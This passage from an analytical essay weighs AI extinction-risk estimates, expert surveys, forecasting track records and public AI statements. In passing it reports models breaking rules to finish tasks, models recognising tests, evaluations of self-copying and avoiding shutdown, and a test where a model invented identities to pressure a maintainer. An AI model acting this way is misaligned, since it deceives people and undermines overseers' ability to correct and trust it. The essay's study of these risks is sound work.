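Most of these questions also don't specify whether respondents should assume that people will take precautions. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares this to a large asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to divert it, and an estimate of the risk that assumed they would succeed would be low, but canceling the mission because of that estimate would be a mistake. Similarly, two AI researchers who agree about the technology might answer 2% and 20% because only one expects governments to step in.

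### Whether worried people answered more often

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part because many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets money from funders who worry about existential risk.

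AI Impacts replies that committed campaigners can only have been a small part of the sample. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on seeing the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

How much bias would it take to change the result? When AI Impacts asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in a separate question, 58% of respondents gave them a probability of at least 5%. Suppose that researchers with this level of worry were k times as likely to respond as the others. If they made up exactly half of all researchers, their share of respondents would be:

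k / (k + 1)

In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If these researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, they would make up only half the field. A difference of that size is quite possible, since women were only about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person AI Impacts invited. The true median could therefore be somewhat below 5%. But worried researchers would be rare only if the bias were much stronger. In the same question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to such outcomes, and even if they had been twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still make up about 23% of the field.

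AI Impacts also checked the respondents least likely to have taken part out of concern. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, at most discussing it a few times, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the headline figure. But it also makes the figure less valuable as expert testimony, because if people who have barely considered the question give the same median, it may be little more than a first impression. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about it had a higher median, 9%. Grace and colleagues point out that more thought should improve predictions, but that worried people may also think about the subject more.

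Non-response may be a bigger problem for O'Donovan and colleagues. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the 4,260 whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those they emailed. They did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

### How much the wording matters

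Dietterich also objected that AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, an assumption that not every researcher accepts. This objection is fair for the separate question about outcomes as bad as extinction, which included the instruction, but not for the three questions in the first table, which produced similar medians without it. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

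AI Impacts' own results give a stronger reason for caution. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and groups of this size would rarely differ so much by chance. Perhaps the words "inability to control" made respondents think of a particular disaster they would otherwise have overlooked.

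The format of the answer can have a far larger effect. In one experiment by forecasting researchers, college graduates who gave the risk of extinction as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something tiny, because a person thinking of one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It adds that researchers who have thought most about the subject, and so have probably met other examples of rare events, don't give lower figures. These arguments make it unlikely that the 5% misstates what the researchers believe. They don't show which format gets more accurate answers, and the lightning example may have pulled the other group's answers too low.

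### Three ways to justify a probability

Better surveys would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can justify an estimate well enough for governments to use it:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a reliable model, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.
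2. Induction fails for extinction by AI, because nothing similar enough has ever happened.
3. Deduction fails, because nobody has a reliable model of how AI and its governance will develop.
4. Judgement fails, because nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting events of this kind.
5. No estimate of the risk is therefore justified well enough to guide policy.

A car insurer uses induction to estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by a fifth, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction risk, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede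 that every event is unique to some degree. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but a forecaster could still look at other countries that had left international agreements.

Deduction can produce a probability without past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, so he only has to count the busts. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining deduction with past cases. They have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them calculate how often large ones happen and how much dust one would throw up. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computing power the human brain uses and when machines will have as much, but that does not show whether people would stay in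 control.

Carlsmith's six-step estimate has the form of a deduction, but the probability of each step comes from his judgement, so the total could range from about 1% to about 40% without any arithmetic mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in a large tournament on existential risks, and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer. Averaging such guesses helps only if they err in different directions. If people become AI researchers because they believe AI will transform the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, most of their guesses may err in the same direction.

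The second and third premises are convincing for the whole path to extinction, but less so for its early steps. AISI and Anthropic have counted cases of models breaking rules to finish a task over many runs, which gives some basis for induction about that behavior. Nobody has comparable figures for whether a far more capable system would try to take over, or whether people could recover if it did. Anyone who rejects an estimate of 10% because these figures are missing would also have to reject an estimate of one in a million.

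### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust an estimate the forecaster can't explain. A good record on elections, they say, would not make anyone believe the same person's prediction that aliens will land within a year. They also argue on mathematical grounds that a record can't show whether somebody exaggerates very small risks.

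Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows the true probability p and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than ε = 1%, so G reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but it could take a very long time for their scores to show it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use two common scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. F's average advantage per question is on the order of ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1. Detecting an advantage of size d therefore takes more than about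 0.1/d² questions, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this would take about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score, and they conclude that nobody could ever detect G's bias.

These huge numbers depend on an easily missed assumption, that F and G answer different questions. Most of the noise then comes from ordinary events, such as close elections, in which one forecaster happens to be luckier than the other. If both answer the same questions, this noise disappears, because F and G give identical forecasts whenever p is above 1% and so get identical scores. They differ only on the rare events. For one of those, F's expected advantage by the logarithmic score is:

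p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)] ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

To average this over all questions, we integrate from 0 to ε, since the advantage is zero everywhere else:

mean = ∫ [p ln(p/ε) + ε − p] dp ≈ −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

The variance comes almost entirely from the few rare events that do happen:

variance ≈ ∫ p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, the expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations:

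N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

This gives N = 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000. The same method gives about 81,000 for the Brier score, whose mean and variance on shared questions are ε³/3 and ε⁴/3. The normal approximation is rough, because only about five of the rare events would happen in 100,000 questions, but the order of magnitude is right. Using shared questions cuts the number needed about a thousandfold for one score and about ten-millionfold for the other. That is still too many for one person, who would have to answer ten questions a day for 30 years.

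A quicker test than comparing total scores is to look only at the events to which G gives exactly 1%. Their true probabilities lie between 0 and 1%, so on average about one in 200 should happen, whereas G's forecasts imply one in 100. Roughly a thousand such forecasts would begin to show the difference. If the true probabilities were around one in a million, 300 forecasts would be enough, because if each event had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the 300 happened. A large forecasting site could run this test, so exaggeration of small risks can sometimes be detected.

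Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection holds even after this correction. We can't collect 300 independent cases of possible extinction by AI, so the test would have to use events such as rare floods or bankruptcies, and someone who judges those well may still exaggerate the risk from AI. The argument about scores therefore adds less than it seems to, and the case against trusting forecasters' judgement depends mainly on how different AI is from anything they have predicted before.

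### Why people still give numbers

The writer Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Every presidential election is unique if we describe it in enough detail, but few people think it meaningless to call one candidate a 70% favourite. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, since they object to the available estimates and not to estimating itself.

Grace replies that policy always rests on some guess about the future, even when a government leaves AI companies alone. Without a trustworthy model, she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. She also thinks the survey refuted the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. This seems to be the survey's most secure finding, because a strong response bias could move the median but could hardly account for so many worried researchers.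 The finding is a reason to investigate the danger, but Grace warns against acting on the exact figures.

Molly Hickman, a forecaster who has worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and the prediction site Metaculus, defends the numbers because they make people say what they mean. One reader may take "negligible" to mean one in a million, and another one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor need numbers for this purpose too. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a 15% estimate of doom, they objected that her estimate was about a thousand times too high for the label.

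Stating probabilities as numbers can also help people find mistakes in someone's reasoning, including Hickman's own. In her example, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. The attack happens, and they raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. But their original estimate should have equaled the average of the estimates they might later hold, weighted by how likely they were to hold each one. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand adds one in 100,000 to that average, which is already ten times their original estimate. They must either have started too low or be overreacting to the attack. If they had only said "very unlikely" before the attack and "unlikely" afterwards, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

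None of this makes a particular number accurate, and a single number can hide how little the person giving it knows. Suppose a researcher finds two views of AI equally plausible, and the risk is one in a million on the first and 10% on the second. The average is about 5%, which is the right figure for calculating expected deaths and the answer that the logarithmic score rewards. But a colleague who is fairly sure that the risk is close to 5% would give the same number. The two should respond differently to new evidence, because a finding that ruled out the first view would double the first researcher's estimate and might barely affect the colleague's.

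A range would show the difference, and it is often precise enough for a decision. On the invented figures used earlier to compare policies, making companies report dangerous incidents was worthwhile if the risk of extinction was above 0.001%, and a ban that every country keeps was worthwhile if the risk was above 2%. If we assume, for illustration, that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% implies a risk of extinction between 0.5% and 20%. Anyone who accepts that range should support incident reports without waiting for a better estimate, but the threshold for a ban falls within it. A person who puts the risk at one in a million would reject both policies on these figures, unless the policies had other benefits. Persuading that person would take an argument about AI itself, because the range only describes the uncertainty of people who already share Carlsmith's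 premises.

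## Whether AI researchers' past predictions are a guide

Goldman thought that a track record may be the best evidence a novice has about an expert, and critics of the warnings about AI often appeal to it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Neither prediction came true on time. The argument that critics build on such cases runs as follows:

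1. AI researchers have been bad at predicting what their technology would do to society.
2. People who are bad at one kind of prediction are usually bad at similar kinds.
3. Extinction by AI would be an effect on society, so predicting it is a similar kind of task.
4. Researchers' warnings of extinction therefore deserve little weight.

### When experts predict well

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled judgement, though Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were remarkably good and Kahneman had run experiments in which quick judgements went wrong. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those clues. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can notice a dangerous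 infection before the blood test comes back positive, because infections have early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. A stock trader may have had as much practice, but if public information could reliably predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

People can't tell from their own confidence whether they have this kind of skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each would perform, even though feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease.

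The best-known study of experts without these advantages is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. The experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts, because tiny accidents can change history. The twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody could specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

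Expertise is usually patchy even within a profession. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. We should likewise expect AI researchers to predict models' abilities better than their effects on society. Researchers test new models every few months, and scores have followed fairly steady trends, so they have had a chance to learn what the next model will be able to do. Effects on society depend on employers, courts, voters and rival companies, which few AI researchers have studied. It also takes years to find out whether a prediction about those effects was right, and the technology has often changed by then.

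Researchers get no feedback on their predictions of extinction itself, only on predictions about earlier steps, such as whether models break rules. Even then, if a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers could draw the wrong conclusion from its behaviour.

### Predicting what AI will be able to do

Simon's forecast was technical, but it was about something twenty years away that nobody had seen, so he could not have learned from similar cases. Most predictions of human-level AI have the same problem. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions that gave a date. More than a third put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed.

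Surveying thousands of researchers has not made forecasts of distant dates much more stable. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They gave an even chance of every occupation being automatable only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes the survey team's caution that participants have no known "unusual skill at forecasting in general".

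Researchers have done better on nearer and more specific milestones. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing high-school essays and folding laundry. Several years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reported a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, where the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%.

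AI researchers' larger recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the progress that followed. He found that the public and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

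The researchers' biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress, and Todd reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

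The LEAP panel's forecasts of task length show how quickly such predictions can become outdated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of software task that a model is expected to complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026, the best model's result was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

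Extrapolating the trend in task length would have given a better forecast. The length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two doublings from 1.5 hours would give 6 hours by the end of the year. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that figure was on track.

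The same LEAP survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Events nearly overtook the panel's forecast on one measure within three weeks. The panel may still be right about 2050, but its record so far gives little reason to trust that date.

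Sceptics' predictions have been more accurate for work that a computer can't mark. By November METR was struggling to measure the models with its existing tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a revised set, which includes longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who has long stressed the gap between tests and open-ended work, said this did not surprise him.

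### Predicting what AI will do to the world

Radiology shows how a reasonable forecast about technology can lead to a bad one about its effects on society. Hinton expected that AI would soon read scans better than people, though he said it might take ten years. Software has since become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry legal responsibility, and hospitals can order more scans when each one is read faster. In 2025 the writer Deena Mousa reported that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and that radiologists' average pay was about 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

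In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, a forecast that was partly technical and partly social. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. At Anthropic, the forecast therefore came true at most about a year late. Other companies may be much further behind, because adopting a tool takes longer than building it.

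The ledger counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The incorrect forecasts include predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This is a poor score, but the ledger deliberately tracks the most prominent public predictions. Extreme claims often attract attention, so we would expect these forecasts to be less accurate than the ones researchers make with less publicity.

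Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* similarly found that capabilities had risen quickly, but that effects on the world, especially public backlash and protests, had come more slowly than expected.

People who warn of disaster can also be good at predicting technical progress. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and in one of its two endings AI kills humanity. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. Its political predictions have been less accurate. In the scenario,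 China's government had merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, but there is no sign that it has done so.

This evidence gives some support to the critics' opening premise, mainly because AI researchers lack the practice and feedback needed to forecast social effects. But the record of past predictions is limited. Critics mostly rely on a few famous quotations, while the larger studies cover predictions about test scores. Several of the famous failures were promises that AI would soon be useful. They suggest that researchers expect technology to spread too quickly, but they are weaker evidence about whether researchers exaggerate danger.

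### Yudkowsky's record

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is a better test case for warnings. He did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that AI could destroy humanity, and he now considers that outcome almost certain. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collects six examples that he thought showed Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

Garfinkel regards two of Yudkowsky's past predictions as fairly clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to cause extinction by default. In 2001 he thought that his small team would build AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The nanotechnology prediction is especially relevant because, as with AI, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

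The other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team writing an AI that needed little computing power and quickly improved itself. He thought economic output might then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. AI has developed through huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky treated incomplete arguments as nearly decisive, relied too much on a theorem about rational choice, and never publicly took his mixed record into account.

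Garfinkel warns that he chose these examples because they were bad, and that a full review would be more favourable. Almost anyone who has made predictions for 25 years will have made six poor ones, so the selection matters a great deal. A fuller list would include a public exchange in February 2022, in which Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and Paul Christiano gave it less than 8%. AI did win gold in 2025, so Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, made the better forecast on this question.

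Garfinkel concluded only that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He still considered AI risk extremely serious. After the discussion that followed his audit, he wrote that he would either drop the claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. His examples are a good reason to doubt a figure near 100%, but much less reason to doubt somebody else's figure of 5% or 10%.

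### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A fair comparison needs many people to answer the same questions before anyone knows the results. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute organised the largest test of this kind for extinction risk. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

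By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
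| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. To compare how well each group understood AI progress, we can divide the experts' probability for each result in the table by the superforecasters', which gives a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour. That greatly overstates the evidence because the results were not independent. Someone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. The ratio of the averages, about 2.5, is more cautious.

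Even the larger figure would not double the estimate of extinction risk. A reader who gives the two groups equal weight would average 3% and 0.38% to get about 1.7%. Favouring the experts by 2.5 to 1 raises the estimate to about 2.3%. Favouring them by 65 to 1 raises it to almost 3%, which is the experts' own figure and therefore the upper limit. The calculation also assumes that the group that was better at predicting test scores is better at predicting extinction by the same ratio, which is doubtful.

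The questions about climate technology give a reason for doubt, because experts expected more progress than superforecasters there too and were further from the truth. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters said 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts in any field tend to expect fast progress, so they seem insightful when it happens.

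On the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

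These rules succeeded partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that nothing changes would also predict every year that humanity will survive, and it would be right every year until humanity went extinct.

The institute checked whether the most accurate forecasters held particular views about long-term risk, but every correlation was close to zero. The analysis could easily have missed a real connection, because the participants differed little in accuracy and only 38 questions had resolved, many on other subjects. Neither side can yet claim that good forecasters agree with it.

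### Whether skill carries over

Critics who cite AI researchers' failed predictions against their warnings of extinction assume that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to the other. It does carry over between many ordinary subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. In all 12 domains, the crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

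Much less is known about forecasts on unusual questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He says researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. Extinction is very different from the traditional questions.

Critics should apply the same standard to people who warn about extinction and people who reassure us about it. If skill at other predictions carries over to predicting extinction, a critic who dismisses Hinton's warning because he was wrong about radiologists should also be wary of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, since they gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred. If skill doesn't carry over, we learn almost nothing about extinction from either Hinton's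 mistake or the superforecasters' success with elections.

The remaining premise, that predicting extinction resembles predicting effects on society, is only partly true. How capable AI becomes and whether it can resist correction are largely technical questions, while how companies and governments respond is a social one. Hinton's record on radiology is therefore more relevant to whether society would adapt in time than to whether a powerful model would follow instructions. If his record shows that he underestimates how well people adapt, that is a reason to lower his estimate of extinction risk somewhat, because adaptation is one thing that could prevent disaster.

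A track record also matters only when we rely on someone's word. The Thiokol engineers had data on cold seals, and their managers could have examined it without knowing how often the engineers had been right before. When a researcher gives an argument that others can check, a bad record is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

### What a bad record should change

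Suppose a reader decides that an expert has a poor record and should count for less. A simple way to represent this is to let w stand for the weight the expert deserves, between 0 and 1:

new estimate = w × expert's estimate + (1 − w) × estimate without the expert

Suppose a reader would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and an expert says 10%. If the reader gives the expert's figure a weight of 0.8, the reader's estimate becomes 8.2%, and reducing the weight to 0.2 lowers it to 2.8%. If the expert had said 0.01% instead, the same reduction in weight would raise the estimate from about 0.2% to about 0.8%. Giving either expert less weight moves the estimate toward the reader's original 1%. A critic who thinks distrust of experts should bring the estimate close to zero needs a separate reason for an original estimate near zero.

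Poor forecasting is also a reason to treat a wider range of outcomes as plausible. Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* describes asking people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI's progress by 2027. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could contain the correct answer. The same overconfidence appeared on all the questions and among both optimists and sceptics.

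Researchers' poor record of prediction can be a reason for more concern rather than comfort. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that AI able to overpower humanity will arrive between 10 and 40 years from now, with a 5% chance that it comes sooner and a 5% chance that it comes later or never. If such ranges are right only half the time, and miss equally often in each direction, the chance that it arrives within 10 years is 25%, five times the researcher's estimate.

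If the errors run mainly in one direction, we should move the whole range as well as widen it. Simon's and Hinton's mistakes would be a reason to move dates later, but the recent errors of superforecasters and most AI experts would be a reason to move them earlier. A forecast can also miss its date and still be right about the event. Hinton and Amodei both gave deadlines that passed, but Amodei's forecast then came true at his own company. If somebody predicts extinction within ten years and nine of them pass safely, we should have less confidence in the date, but the danger might only have been delayed.

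### When a record would favour one side

Past predictions can help decide between worried people and sceptics if both gave probabilities for the same events in advance, those probabilities differed, and the events bear on what they disagree about. Forecasts of AI test scores often meet neither of the last two conditions. Epoch AI found that people who expected powerful AI soon and people who expected it much later predicted benchmark scores in 2025 about equally well. Even a large difference in accuracy would mostly have shown who understood the speed of progress, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting AI to escape control.

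The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about the risk from AI. Some of them put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and others put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether outside evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. They disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030.

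Forecasts on a series of questions about AI's behaviour could provide more evidence. Suppose researchers had been asked in 2025 how likely it was that an AI model would deceive a real person within two years without being instructed to, and the worried ones had said 70% and the sceptics 10%. The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, in which a model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, would have favoured the worried side by 7 to 1. Two years without such a case would have favoured the sceptics by 3 to 1, since they had given that result a 90% chance and the worried side had given it 30%. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on details such as whether behaviour during a test counts.

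The persuasion tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. They include how AI has affected spending and employment, and whether Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance that he will at 9%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. The answers will give more evidence of how well forecasters predict the speed of AI progress and its economic effects, but most of these questions do not test whether people can keep a very capable system under control.

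## What a signature on a public statement asserts

Most people who have signed warnings about AI have never published a forecast that anyone could score. Often the signature is the only public evidence of what they think, and it can mean several things. A signatory may believe every word of the text, or may support what it asks a government to do without accepting all the reasons. Some sign to be counted among those who are worried, and others to start a discussion.

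Suppose 200 parents sign a petition for a lower speed limit outside a school. One thinks a car will probably kill a child within the year. Another thinks that is very unlikely but can't stand the noise, and a third signed because a friend was collecting signatures. The council can conclude that 200 parents are willing to ask for a lower limit, but not that 200 parents expect a death. Only the first parent is giving testimony about the danger, and the petition doesn't show which signature is theirs.

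### Five statements about AI

Campaigners and researchers have collected signatures for five prominent statements about AI since 2023. Only one, the *Statement on AI Risk*, refers to a risk of extinction in the text people signed.

| Statement | Signatories | Who could sign, and checks on names | What the signed text calls for | Does it assert a risk of extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (Future of Life Institute, March 2023) | Over 1,000 at first, later over 30,000 | Anyone; no checks at first | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI | No, but it asks whether we should risk losing control of civilisation |
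| *Statement on AI Risk* (Center for AI Safety, 30 May 2023) | Over 350 at first, mostly scientists and executives | Experts and public figures; email or personal contact | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Yes, without a probability |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 22 October 2025) | Over 1,000 at first, soon over 50,000 | Anyone | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | No, only the introduction mentions extinction |
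| Pro-Human AI Declaration (Future of Life Institute and allies, 4 March 2026) | 908 people and 313 organisations by 5 December 2026 | Prominent people and organisations; work email preferred | The "spirit" of 33 principles | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (staff of AI companies, 28 July 2026) | 1,134 on the first day, 267 of them anonymous | AI company staff; the list gives employers | US support for tools that could slow AI development | No, but it warns of losing control |

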